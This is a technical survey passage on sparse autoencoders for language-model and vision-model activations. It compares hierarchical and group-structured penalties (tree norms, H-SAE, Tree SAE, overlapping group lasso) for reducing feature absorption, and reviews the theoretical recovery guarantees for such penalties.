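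A single weight cannot suit every child. When the three children in the toy model occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, the best weight was about 0.17, but the parent's latent still contained some of the most common child and was still partly suppressed on the rarest. The one-latent formula suggests that this happens because the parent's atom takes on more of a child that occurs more often (a share of 0.02, 0.24 and 0.62 at those three frequencies), whereas the saving from silencing the parent on a given input does not depend on how often such inputs occur. The remaining absorption is awkward for monitoring because it affects the rare subtypes, which test data are most likely to lack. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but leave this to future work.

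### Halving the penalty from group to group

The Exponentially-Weighted Group SAE is the nearest thing to a direct test of a weighted group penalty on language-model activations. Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, a paper for a 2025 workshop, divide the latents into five groups and halve the penalty from each group to the next:

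$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{\mathrm{base}} \times 0.5^k$$

They argue that a uniform penalty makes the "short" feature more likely to absorb the "starts with S" feature. In their abstract, they report less absorption with good reconstruction but give no figures.

In the two-feature example, suppose the parent's latent is in a group with weight $w_p$ and the child's is in a group with weight $w_c$. The faithful code for $p+c$ then has a penalty of $w_p + w_c$, and the absorbed code, with the merged atom in the child's group, has a penalty of $\sqrt2\,w_c$. The faithful code has the lower penalty only if $w_p$ is less than about $0.41\,w_c$. Setting $w_p$ to half of $w_c$ is not enough, because the penalties are then $1.5\,w_c$ for the faithful code and $1.41\,w_c$ for the absorbed one. Halving $w_p$ again is enough, because it reduces the faithful code's penalty to $1.25\,w_c$. Each group has only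 one active latent, so these results are the same whether a group's penalty uses the sum or the Euclidean length of its latents.

As with the tree norm, there is a way around the penalty. If the merged atom moves into the parent's lightly penalised group, two steps away, its penalty falls from 1.41 to 0.35. Only competition for places in that group would prevent this.

Li and Ren also interpret negative correlations between groups as confirmation of a hierarchy. But a child's latent should fire only when its parent's does, so the latents of a true pair should be positively correlated. Absorption, which stops the parent's latent from firing when the child's does, would lower the correlation.

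### A small autoencoder under each latent

The other approach builds the hierarchy into the code itself. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a second vector, which distinguishes corgis from other dogs and lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Their H-SAE gives each general latent its own small autoencoder for that subspace. It processes an activation in four steps:

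1. The top-level encoder keeps the 32 largest general latents.
2. For each of these, a learned matrix reduces the activation to four or eight dimensions.
3. A small autoencoder with 16 or 64 sublatents picks the single largest one.
4. A second matrix maps the result back, and the decoder adds it to the general latent's own contribution.

A sublatent can therefore fire only if its general latent is active. This also saves computation, since only 32 of the small autoencoders run on each token. The loss is the full reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the error of the top level alone, which trains the general latents to represent something themselves. In small tests, two further penalties made no obvious difference to the hierarchy, although one reduced the number of dead latents.

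Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs and TopK autoencoders on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the TopK autoencoders at every size they tested. Part of this gain must come from extra capacity. An H-SAE with about 16,000 general latents and 16 sublatents under each has more than 250,000 sublatents, and it activates 32 of them for each token in addition to 32 general latents.

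On the first-letter test, the H-SAE had less absorption than the TopK autoencoder, and its absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. The absorption score is based on projection, and at layer 20 it provides little evidence about how the model spells.

Muchane and colleagues also looked for duplicate latents, such as separate ones for an English and a French full stop. They had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into three other languages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. The table converts their results into the average number of latents, out of eight, that two languages shared.

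| Languages | TopK | H-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| English and French | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| English and Spanish | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| English and German | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| French and Spanish | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| French and German | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Spanish and German | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The H-SAE shares 0.7 to 0.9 more latents in every pair. The gain is modest, and more than half of the strongest latents still differ between English and each of the other languages.

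The learned families are often sensible, but they are not always strict hierarchies. A latent for airports has a sublatent for US airports, which is a subtype. A latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce and engagement, and one for the Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford. Divorce is not a kind of marriage, so the gate seems to group related topics as well as general concepts with their specific cases.

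### Tree SAE

Cao and colleagues arrange a single dictionary into two or four levels and assign each latent below the first level either to a parent in an earlier level or to the root, which is always open. If $a(i)$ is the parent of latent $i$, the final value of the latent is

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_{a(i)}^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction error after each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. TopK selects the active latents separately in each level. With 32 active latents, the two-level version keeps 26 of its 6,144 first-level latents and 6 of its 18,432 second-level latents.

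A fixed tree would waste latents, because a child whose parent rarely fires gets almost no training. Every few thousand steps, the method adds up the training loss on the inputs where each parent fires, then decides how many children each parent should have by maximizing the smallest loss per child. For example, if two parents have total losses of 12 and 4 and there are four children to place, the first parent gets three and the second gets one. The method only moves children that have not fired for 10 million tokens.

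Halfway through training, all children that are still dead move to the root, where they can fire without an active parent. This improves reconstruction, but it also creates positions that merged atoms can occupy without a parent. The first level also provides such positions.

Cao and colleagues give an argument for why summing the error over levels keeps parents relevant. Consider inputs that contain only the child's concept, and let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the cosine similarities of the parent's and child's atoms with that concept. If the two atoms are nearly perpendicular, the ordinary loss and the two-level loss are approximately

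$$1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$$

The ordinary loss can reach zero with $S_p = 0$ and $S_c = 1$, where the parent is unrelated to its child. Under the two-level loss, that solution has an error of 1, which falls as the parent turns towards the child's concept. But the two-level loss is lowest at $S_p = 1$, where the parent is identical to the child, and only the parent's other inputs prevent this. The same pressure that keeps a parent relevant therefore also causes hedging. Cao and colleagues do not measure hedging, although the first level of their four-level version has only 1,536 latents.

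### How a nearly silent parent opens the gate

The gate only requires the parent's activation to be above zero, so the time latent's weak firing on "Republican" and "Democrat" allows its unrelated political child to fire.

Training can reward a parent latent for firing weakly on an unrelated input just so that its child can fire. Suppose the input is a unit vector for politics, perpendicular to the atom for time, and the time latent has a child whose atom matches the input. If the time latent stays at zero, the child cannot fire, and the squared error is 1 at each level, or 2 in total. If the time latent fires at 0.05, it adds an error of 0.0025 at each level, but the child can now reconstruct the input, so the total falls to 1.005. The time latent takes up one of the first level's places, but it need not represent anything the child represents.

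A true parent can be nearly inactive in the same way. If the parent fires at only 0.05 on $p+c$ and the child supplies the rest, the gate is open and activation coverage is perfect, even though absorption is almost complete. The gate doesn't prevent this, but the loss penalises it because the error after the first level is 1.90 instead of 1.

H-SAE has a similar weakness, because it does not scale a sublatent's contribution by the value of the general latent above it (its parent). Requiring the parent to be among the 32 largest general latents makes very weak parents less likely. A stricter gate could require the parent to be at least as active as the sublatent, which would rule out both examples.

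### Four designs on GPT-2 Small

Cao and colleagues compared Tree SAE with TopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of 24,576 latents each. Tree SAE, TopK and Matryoshka used between 32 and 80 active latents per token, while the Matching Pursuit SAE determined its own number up to a limit.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) adapts Matching Pursuit to autoencoders by selecting latents one at a time. The encoder picks the latent whose decoder direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. Each remainder is perpendicular to the direction just removed, so a specific latent can add detail that the general latent before it missed. On synthetic hierarchies, this method recovered structure that BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs missed.

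But the method does not discourage absorption. If the dictionary contains both $p$ and the merged atom $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, the merged atom has an overlap of 1.41 with $p+c$, and $p$ has an overlap of 1. The search picks the merged atom, nothing is left to explain, and the parent stays silent. The results on GPT-2 fit this account:

| Measure | Matryoshka | Matching Pursuit | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
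| Absorption and splitting | much better than TopK | worse than TopK | about level with Matryoshka |
| Composition | lowest | higher than TopK | slightly above Matryoshka |
| Reconstruction | worse than Tree SAE | best | better than TopK |
| Readable labels | about level with Tree SAE | worst | about level with Matryoshka |
| Coherent parent-child pairs | fewer than Tree SAE | fewer than Tree SAE | most |

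Adding gates to the nested loss therefore did not clearly reduce absorption at this size. Tree SAE did better than Matryoshka in smaller dictionaries of about 6,000 latents, and the two were again similar at about 49,000. The gates may still have helped reconstruction, which was better than with Matryoshka training.

Tree SAE's clearest gain was in parent-child pairs that meet the reconstruction condition. Its loss encourages pairs to meet this condition, so some advantage was likely, though some assigned pairs still fail. Tree SAE also had the most coherent pairs when the researchers ignored its assigned links and searched for pairs by co-activation, as they did for the other designs. The advantage must therefore come partly from the dictionary itself, not just from having a list of parents.

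Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that they cover different cases. But allowing only a few latents to be active per level would also keep this figure low.

Cao and colleagues list a high number of dead latents as a limitation. A separate run had almost none when it used an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents on the remaining error, at all four levels. Without reallocation, one level ended with 8% dead latents. The main experiments used this loss only at the first level, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. The researchers think a softer gate might work better than more elaborate reallocation.

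### Are the learned trees real?

The doubt about tidy trees of image patches also applies to language models. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, the concepts that latents detected formed a hierarchy even though the labels contained no parent-child relations. The hierarchy came from the geometry of the regions in which latents fire.

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains a series of autoencoders together with the parent-child links between their latents, rather than fixing the links in advance, and adds a loss that keeps linked latents aligned. Learned links still need an independent test of what they mean. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* applies such a test to autoencoders trained on images and finds that a sensible hierarchy can usually be built from the latents, but that existing methods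 struggle to build a good one.

A hierarchy may also change between training runs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that nested losses keep early latents general but don't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another run or at another sparsity level.

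## Overlapping groups and the choice of groups

A tree gives each concept at most one parent, but many concepts have several. Paris is both a capital and French, and neither category contains the other, since Ottawa is a capital outside France and Cannes is French but not a capital. If a tree places "Paris" under "capital", the "French" latent can be inactive on Paris without extra penalty. Overlapping groups can express both links. Statisticians have built two norms from such groups, and the norms allow different supports even when the groups are the same.

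### Two norms from the same groups

Number the latents 1 for "capital", 2 for "Paris" and 3 for "French", and let the groups be {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Jenatton, Audibert and Bach (2009), in *Structured Variable Selection with Sparsity-Inducing Norms*, add up the lengths of the groups, as the tree norm does:

$$\Omega_{\mathrm{sum}}(z) = \lVert (z_1, z_2) \rVert_2 + \lVert (z_2, z_3) \rVert_2$$

This penalty sets whole groups to zero, so a latent is zero if any of its groups is zero. The set of zero latents is therefore a union of groups, which leaves four possible supports: ∅, {1}, {3} and {1, 2, 3}. "Paris" can be active only if both of its parents are active.

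The latent group lasso, which Obozinski, Jacob and Vert (2011), in *Group Lasso with Overlaps*, developed from their 2009 proposal, splits the code into one piece per group and adds up the lengths of the pieces:

$$\Omega_{\mathrm{latent}}(z) = \min_{u + v = z} \; \lVert u \rVert_2 + \lVert v \rVert_2$$

Here $u$ may be nonzero only in {1, 2} and $v$ only in {2, 3}. ("Latent" refers to the hidden pieces $u$ and $v$, not to the latents of an autoencoder.) If one piece is removed, "Paris" stays active as long as the other contains it. The support itself is now a union of groups: ∅, {1, 2}, {2, 3} or {1, 2, 3}. "Paris" therefore needs only one active parent, and neither parent can be active without "Paris".

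For these two groups, the latent norm equals $\sqrt{z_2^2 + (|z_1| + |z_3|)^2}$, so the penalties are easy to compare when every active latent is 1.

| Active latents | $\ell_1$ | Summed norm | Latent norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| capital, Paris | 2 | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| capital, French | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| all three | 3 | 2.83 | 2.24 |

Under the summed norm, "Paris" alone has a penalty of 2, and each parent adds another 0.41. Under the latent norm, the second parent adds 0.82.

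Jenatton and colleagues prove that the rule about zeros holds with probability one for exact solutions that use few enough atoms. A ReLU can break the rule, as it can with a tree.

### Several parents

With the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, only the summed norm requires both parents to be active whenever latent 2 is. But Yan and Bien show that either norm can enforce this rule with suitable groups. For the summed norm, each group contains a latent and its descendants, which here gives {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {2}. For the latent norm, each group contains a latent and its ancestors, which here gives {1}, {3} and {1, 2, 3}. Both norms then allow the supports ∅, {1}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The added support {1, 3} is useful because text about a French regional capital should activate both parents without "Paris".

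Both norms can enforce a hierarchy because the supports that satisfy the rule "no child without all its parents" are closed under both intersection and union. The summed norm requires closure under intersection, meaning that whatever two allowed supports have in common is also allowed. The latent norm requires closure under union. Other patterns have only one of these properties. Two separate runs of neighbouring positions do not combine into a single run, so a model that must select one unbroken run needs the summed norm. Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity*, give the selection of whole gene pathways as a natural case for the latent norm. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) calls the two constructions essentially complementary.

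For hierarchies, the choice depends on how each norm shrinks the code. As in a tree, the summed norm shrinks more specific latents harder than the latent norm does, and every extra parent adds to the shrinkage. The latent norm shrinks latents more evenly, but it is sensitive to the group weights. If {1}, {3} and {1, 2, 3} all have weight 1, assigning the whole code to the largest group never gives a larger penalty than using the smaller ones. The norm then reduces to the Euclidean length of the whole code, which does not encourage sparsity within the code. According to *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011), weights matter much more when groups overlap, because they influence which supports can occur.

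Suppose that "capital", "French" and whatever is specific to Paris have perpendicular unit directions, and that the activation for the token "Paris" is their sum. An absorbed dictionary stores this sum in one atom, whose latent has the value $\sqrt3$. The following penalties are calculated from the definitions, not measured on a trained model. The latent norm weights each group by the square root of its size.

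| Penalty | Faithful code | Merged atom in the place of "Paris" | Merged atom with no parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 3 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Summed norm, descendant groups | 3.83 | 5.20 | 1.73 |
| Latent norm, ancestor groups | 3 | 3 | 1.73 |

As with a tree, the summed norm penalizes full absorption in the child's position, while the latent norm neither penalizes nor rewards it. Neither norm discourages a merged atom outside the hierarchy. Using such an atom lowers the summed norm's penalty by 55%, compared with 41% for a child with one parent, so having more parents increases the incentive to merge. Partial absorption also remains possible, as in a tree.

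### Computing the code

The one-pass method for trees works because any two groups in a tree are either separate or nested. The groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap without being nested, so shrinking either group changes "Paris" and therefore the length of the other group. With a provisional code of (1, 1, 1) and a threshold of 0.5, shrinking {1, 2} first gives (0.65, 0.37, 0.58), while shrinking {2, 3} first gives (0.58, 0.37, 0.65). The correct answer is (0.59, 0.42, 0.59), in which the two parents have equal values because the problem is symmetric in them.

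For Euclidean lengths, Yan and Bien describe a method that cycles through the groups until the code stops changing. At each group, it adds back what it subtracted for that group on the previous pass and recomputes the shrinkage. Mairal and colleagues also use the alternating direction method of multipliers, which gives every group its own copy of its latents, shrinks the copies separately and gradually makes them equal. This method always converges, but its speed depends heavily on a tuning parameter.

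If the norm measures each group by its largest absolute value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the problem can be solved exactly as a network flow. Each group can remove up to $\lambda$ times its weight from its members, divided among them in any way, and the amounts that different groups remove from one latent add up. Shrinkage flows from a source to the groups, with a limit on how much each group receives, and then from each group to its latents. The best flow minimises the sum of the squared values left over. In the example, each group can remove 0.5, so the two together can remove 1. The best flow removes 1/3 from every latent, with each group taking 1/3 from its parent latent and 1/6 from "Paris". The code becomes (0.67, 0.67, 0.67). This method does not work if the norm measures groups by Euclidean length, because the limit then applies to the square root of the sum of the squared amounts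 instead of to their sum.

Mairal and colleagues prove that the flow method computes the operator exactly in polynomial time. An earlier report, *Network Flow Algorithms for Structured Sparsity* (Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues, 2010), describes the method as scaling to millions of variables, which is enough for one code of a big dictionary. But an autoencoder needs a code for every token, and Dalili and Mahdavi trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens.

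The latent norm requires less computation. Obozinski and colleagues show that it is equivalent to an ordinary group norm on a longer code, in which each shared latent has a separate copy in every group that contains it. The groups in the longer code don't overlap, so an encoder could shrink each one in a single step and then add up the copies. If every specific concept had two parents, this code would have about three entries per specific concept, which is manageable. However, there is often more than one best way to divide a code among the groups. With four latents and the groups {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}, a code that uses all four latents never has a unique best division. An active group would then be poor evidence that its concept is present, even if the individual latents were correct.

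### Neighbourhoods on a grid

Both norms require someone to choose the groups. Jenatton and colleagues automate part of this choice with a procedure that takes a list of acceptable supports, closed under intersection, and returns the smallest set of groups that produces it. On a 20-by-20 grid, for example, 76 groups (every block of rows or columns that starts at an edge) are enough to produce all 44,100 possible rectangles. But nobody has such a list of supports for the concepts in a language model.

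Another option is to fix the groups before training and let training determine where each concept goes. Mairal and colleagues arranged 400 atoms on a 20-by-20 grid whose opposite edges join, and made every 3-by-3 or 4-by-4 neighbourhood a group. They trained on 100,000 image patches of 12 by 12 pixels, using the summed norm with Euclidean lengths because largest absolute values suited the task less well. The atoms became small edge detectors that changed smoothly from one position to the next. The team set the penalty's strength so that the error's length was about 40% of the patch's, which yielded "visually interesting dictionaries". They judged the grids by eye and reported no measurement of whether the arrangement helped reconstruction.

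The norm explains the smoothness because it penalises two active atoms less when they are neighbours. With 3-by-3 groups, each atom is in nine groups. Two distant atoms at value 1 have a total penalty of 18, but two adjacent atoms share six groups and have a penalty of 14.5. Atoms that are often active together therefore tend to become neighbours. This would bring a parent and child together, but it would not stop absorption, because a single merged atom at $\sqrt2$ has a penalty of 12.7. That is 12% less than the penalty for the faithful pair when adjacent, compared with a 29% reduction under $\ell_1$. A flat grid also has too few adjacent positions to place "starts with S" next to the atoms for thousands of words.

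### Groups measured from the model

Another option is to measure how a model arranges its concepts and build the penalty from that. *Basic Structure* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2025), a post in a LessWrong series on structured priors for autoencoders, applies the measuring step to synthetic embeddings of five family relations. The average cosine similarity was about 0.72 within a category and 0.18 between categories, so the similarity matrix had two blocks of high similarity along its diagonal.

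The post proposes three priors based on such patterns and leaves training with them to later posts. Two are for a variational autoencoder, which treats latents as random variables with an assumed distribution. One of these would make latents correlated within a block and independent between blocks. The other, meant for hierarchies, would place latents in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which distances can match those in a tree. The third proposal is a graph-Laplacian penalty, which adds up the squared differences between linked latents:

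$$\lambda \sum_{(i,j)\ \mathrm{linked}} (z_i - z_j)^2$$

One of the post's own findings counts against separate blocks. "Parent", "sibling" and "grandparent" are in the nuclear-family block, which leaves "uncle" in the in-law block with "spouse". Yet a linear combination of "parent" and "sibling" predicted "uncle" well, with an error of about 1 compared with at least 7 for a random target. Like "Paris", "uncle" is related to more than one concept, and disjoint blocks can't represent a relation between concepts in different blocks.

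The graph penalty can represent any set of links, but it treats both ends of a link alike. On the token "short", it favours a faithful code with parent and child both at 1, which has no penalty, over an absorbed code of $(0, \sqrt2)$, which has a penalty of $2\lambda$. But when the parent is 1, each inactive child also adds $\lambda$, and the parent "starts with S" has thousands of inactive children on any token. The penalty would therefore push the parent towards zero almost everywhere. It is also quadratic, so it produces no exact zeros.

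*Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* suggests a different use of a graph, in which each link becomes a group of two in the latent norm. Researchers could link latents based on how often they fire together in a trained dictionary. However, an absorbed parent never fires together with its child, so the graph would lack the link that could correct the absorption.

### Grouping image regions instead of latents

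Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, sidestep the question of which latents belong together. Their S²AE groups inputs. It divides each image into regions of patches that are close together and attend to one another, then adds two penalties to a TopK autoencoder for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. Let $s_j^g$ be the length of latent $j$'s values across the patches of region $g$. With $G$ regions and $N$ latents, the penalties are

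$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{group}} = \frac1G \sum_g \sum_j s_j^g, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{excl}} = \frac1N \sum_j \Big( \sum_g s_j^g \Big)^2$$

The group penalty encourages the patches of one region to use the same few latents. The exclusive penalty is higher when a latent fires in several regions. Liao and colleagues replace each value with 1 or 0 before computing the penalties, which avoids shrinkage.

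At layer 15, the overlap between the patches that activate a latent and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The autoencoder used between 180 and 215 latents per input instead of 256, and still explained over 99% of the variance. But the regions in this test come from the same clustering method as the regions in training, so the score mostly confirms that the penalties did their job. A separate test of each penalty shows which one mattered:

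| Penalties | Overlap with regions | Agreement between patches in a region |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive penalty produced the whole gain in overlap. The group norm alone had little effect. Patches in the same region used less consistent sets of latents with both penalties than with neither.

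The effect on meaning is also mixed. Among latents that respond to both images and text, the share whose image and text meanings matched rose at every layer tested, including from 32.7% to 36.6% at layer 10. But the share of interpretable latents that respond to both fell from 77.0% to 48.2% at that layer. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion of interpretable latents with matching meanings, which fell from about 25% to 18%. This proportion also fell at layers 15 and 20 but rose slightly at layer 5. Latents that respond only to images became less coherent at layers 10, 15 and 20.

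Both penalties sum a separate term for each latent, so they still reward absorption, and the exclusive penalty rewards it more strongly. Suppose an image shows a golden retriever and a poodle, each covering $n$ patches. Before averaging over latents, a "dog" latent that fires on both animals adds $(\sqrt n + \sqrt n)^2 = 4n$ to the exclusive penalty, and each breed latent adds $n$, so the faithful code totals $6n$. If the "dog" latent does not fire and the breed latents absorb its direction, the total is $2n$. Penalizing a latent for firing in several regions is reasonable when it mixes a bench with grass, but the same penalty applies to every general concept that appears twice in an image.

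### Blocks built from labelled objects

If people can label the concepts, the labels can define the groups. Guided Group Featurizers (GGF), the method of Chang and Krutsylo, keeps the disjoint blocks and TopK selection of the Vanilla BSF. Training has three stages:

1. For each of 75 object categories in COCO, a set of photographs with outlined objects, the strongest directions among the patches inside the outlines become the starting atoms of one block.
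2. The autoencoder trains on reconstruction alone for a while, and each category then gets the blocks that represent it best.
3. Two further losses reward a category's blocks for reproducing the difference between the object and its surroundings, and for being longest on the object's patches.

The researchers trained on DINOv3 activations and compared GGF with a Vanilla BSF and with a supervised version that had the same object losses but random starting atoms. To measure coherence, they had a language model judge whether pairs of a block's strongest image regions shared a specific meaning, without being told which method each pair came from. The table gives averages over seven training orders, with 75 blocks per dictionary.

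| Measure | GGF | Supervised Vanilla | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, all categories labelled | 93.4% | 67.9% | 59.9% |
| Coherence, about half labelled | 79.9% | 72.8% | 60.4% |
| Withheld categories: images detected by one block | 66.1% | 59.2% | 57.2% |

The last row is the most informative because it covers categories whose labels were not used in training. For categories with labels, a user could train a linear probe instead. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, guidance on some concepts seems to improve the organisation of others by seven to nine percentage points. However, the researchers used labels after training to choose the block and its threshold, and the withheld objects could appear in the training images.

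A larger experiment with 4,096 blocks of 12 atoms each separated the effects of the starting atoms and the losses. "Capture" is the share of the difference between an object and its surroundings that one block reproduces. "Localisation" is how well the block's length ranks object patches above other patches.

| Training | Capture | Localisation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 21.4% | 51.7% | 80.4% |
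| Labelled starting atoms only | 23.6% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
| Object losses added, fixed weights | 42.3% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| Full GGF | 42.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The blocks learned where an object is mainly from the starting atoms, and the losses doubled how much of the object the blocks contain. The best block for a category still reproduced less than half of the contrast, so labels reduced the splitting of concepts between blocks but did not end it. The gain also came with a 3.4-point drop in explained variance. GGF does not address overlap, since COCO's categories form a flat list and each block is separate.

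### An untested combination

No published experiment appears to train a dictionary on a language model's activations with either overlapping norm. The nearest work uses disjoint groups, gates, or learned trees such as those of Luo and colleagues. The computation required by the proximal step may be one reason, though the copying method would avoid most of it for the latent norm. Choosing the groups is probably the harder problem.

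Spelling would make a good first test because the correct groups are already known. "Short" starts with S and ends with T, so it has two parents that anyone can check, and researchers would only need to add a last-letter version of the existing first-letter test. They could then compare a tree that includes one of the parents with overlapping groups that include both, and see whether the second parent's latent still fires on "short".

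## Recovery guarantees when the dictionary is known

Statisticians and signal-processing researchers have proved when structured penalties work, but for an easier problem than training an autoencoder. Most of their theorems assume that the atoms and groups are known and only the code is unknown. Some guarantee that the method finds the right support, while others bound the distance between its code and the true one or the number of measurements it needs.

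A measurement here is one recorded number that mixes many coefficients. For an autoencoder, the measurements are the entries of the activation. An activation in GPT-2 Small has a fixed 768 entries, so the last question becomes how many active latents we can determine from 768 measurements.

The "true code" in these theorems is defined relative to the dictionary. In the absorbed dictionary of the two-feature example, the true code for $p+c$ is $(0, \sqrt2)$, so a method that recovers it perfectly still leaves the parent's latent at zero. These guarantees therefore apply to encoders and do not show that the atoms are faithful.

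### How large is the error?

Suppose that an activation is $x = Dz$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each entry. Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, compare the group lasso (least squares with a group-norm penalty) with the ordinary lasso, which uses the $\ell_1$ norm. Let $g$ of the $m$ groups cover the support of $z$, and let those $g$ groups contain $k$ latents in total. For unit-length atoms, a fixed confidence level and some constant factors, the squared errors in the code are at most about

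$$\sigma^2\,(k + g\ln m) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma^2\,\lVert z \rVert_0 \ln p$$

for the group lasso and the lasso respectively, where $p$ is the number of latents and $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number that are nonzero. The term $k$ comes from estimating the values. The logarithms come from the search. Noise can make an inactive candidate look active, and the largest such fluke grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The lasso incurs this cost for every active latent, but the group lasso incurs it only once per active group.

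The result needs two main assumptions. First, the noise must not correlate too strongly with any one group, which holds for independent Gaussian noise. Second, the atoms in any moderately small collection of groups must be far from linearly dependent. This is weaker than the lasso's equivalent assumption because it concerns only whole groups, not every subset of latents.

At the size of the main SASA dictionary for GPT-2, 20 of 4,096 groups are active and each has six atoms, so $k = 120$ and $p = 24{,}576$. If all 120 latents are needed, the formulas give:

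| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | $120 + 20 \times 8.32$ | 286 |
| Lasso | $120 \times 10.11$ | 1,213 |

A direct calculation from the formulas suggests that grouping could reduce the squared error by a factor of about four, but it leaves out the constants and is not a published result for SASA. SASA also selects its groups with a hard rule instead of the group norm.

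### When groups make things worse

The group lasso formula counts every latent in an active group, even those that should be zero. If only one latent is nonzero in each of the 20 groups, the lasso's figure falls to 202 while the group lasso's stays at 286. With two per group, the lasso's figure is 404. By this measure, grouping helps only if more than about 1.4 of the six latents in an active group are nonzero on average. Groups for months or weekdays should meet this condition easily, but a dictionary of mostly one-dimensional concepts would not.

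Huang and Zhang tested this in simulations with 512 coefficients, 64 of them nonzero, and 192 random measurements. The groups matched the signal exactly in one example and were too large in another, so that only a quarter of the coefficients in the 16 active groups were nonzero. The recovery error is the length of the difference between the recovered and true codes, divided by the length of the true code. The last two rows of the table show the values from the formulas above for the same settings.

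| | Correct groups of 4 | Groups of 16, a quarter used |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, recovery error | 0.344 | 0.362 |
| Group lasso, recovery error | 0.042 | 0.669 |
| Lasso, formula | 399 | 399 |
| Group lasso, formula | 142 | 311 |

With oversized groups, the group lasso did much worse than the lasso, although its formula still gives the smaller number. The same was true of averages over 100 runs. A calculated fourfold advantage, as in the SASA calculation, is therefore encouraging but could be much smaller in practice.

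Uneven group sizes cause another problem. In a further simulation, half of the groups contained a single coefficient and the rest were large. The group lasso did better than the lasso when the active groups were large and worse when they were all single coefficients. Huang and Zhang attribute this to the penalty being weaker for large groups, and argue that adjusting the weights does not solve the problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram had similar trouble with TopK when they mixed block sizes.

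Huang and Zhang attribute the group lasso's poorer performance on partly used groups to shrinkage. The penalty has to be strong enough to overcome the noise, but at that strength it biases the estimate by an amount that grows with $k$. They regard this as inherent to the group lasso. *Learning with Structured Sparsity* (Huang, Zhang and Metaxas, 2009) developed a broader theory for structures that the group lasso does not handle.

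### How many measurements are needed?

Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, answer this question by counting supports. For a random measurement matrix, the number of measurements has to be a constant times

$$K + \ln(\text{number of allowed supports})$$

where $K$ is the number of nonzero coefficients. Ruling out supports in advance reduces the second term.

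If any $K$ of $N$ coefficients may be active, recovery requires on the order of $K\ln(N/K)$ measurements. For $K$ active blocks of $J$ coefficients each, chosen from $N$ blocks, it requires on the order of $JK + K\ln(N/K)$, compared with $JK\ln(N/K)$ without the block structure. At SASA's size, these come to 226 with the block structure and 639 without it. Both are below 768, but they omit constant factors that make the comparison less reassuring.

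Huang and Zhang give explicit constants for a related requirement, that a random matrix approximately preserves the length of every group-sparse code. If lengths may change by up to 50%, 95% confidence requires about 15,000 measurements for 20 groups of six latents and about 35,000 for 120 separate latents. Grouping more than halves the requirement, but an activation with 768 entries is still far too small for either guarantee. The constants are deliberately cautious, so missing these thresholds does not show that recovery would fail.

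Tree structure reduces the number of measurements needed even more. Baraniuk and colleagues consider binary trees in which a coefficient can be active only if its parent is. Such a tree has at most $(2e)^K/(K+1)$ connected subtrees with $K$ nodes that include the root, however large the full tree is. The logarithm of this bound grows in proportion to $K$, so the number of measurements does too, without the factor $\ln(N/K)$.

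The experimental results are consistent with this. On signals of length 1,024 made of smooth pieces with jumps between them, the tree method recovered the signal almost perfectly from $3K$ measurements, while the same algorithm without the tree needed $5K$. Each time the signal's length doubled, the ordinary method needed about $K$ more measurements, while the tree method needed nearly the same number as before.

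The saving depends on each node having few children. If each node can have up to $b$ children, the same kind of bound grows as $(eb)^K$, so its logarithm grows by $1 + \ln b$ per active node. This is 1.7 for a binary tree and 7.9 for a tree with up to 1,000 children per node. The second figure is higher than the 6.3 per latent for choosing 120 of 24,576 latents with no structure. "Starts with S" has thousands of children, so this argument gives little reason to expect a saving for spelling.

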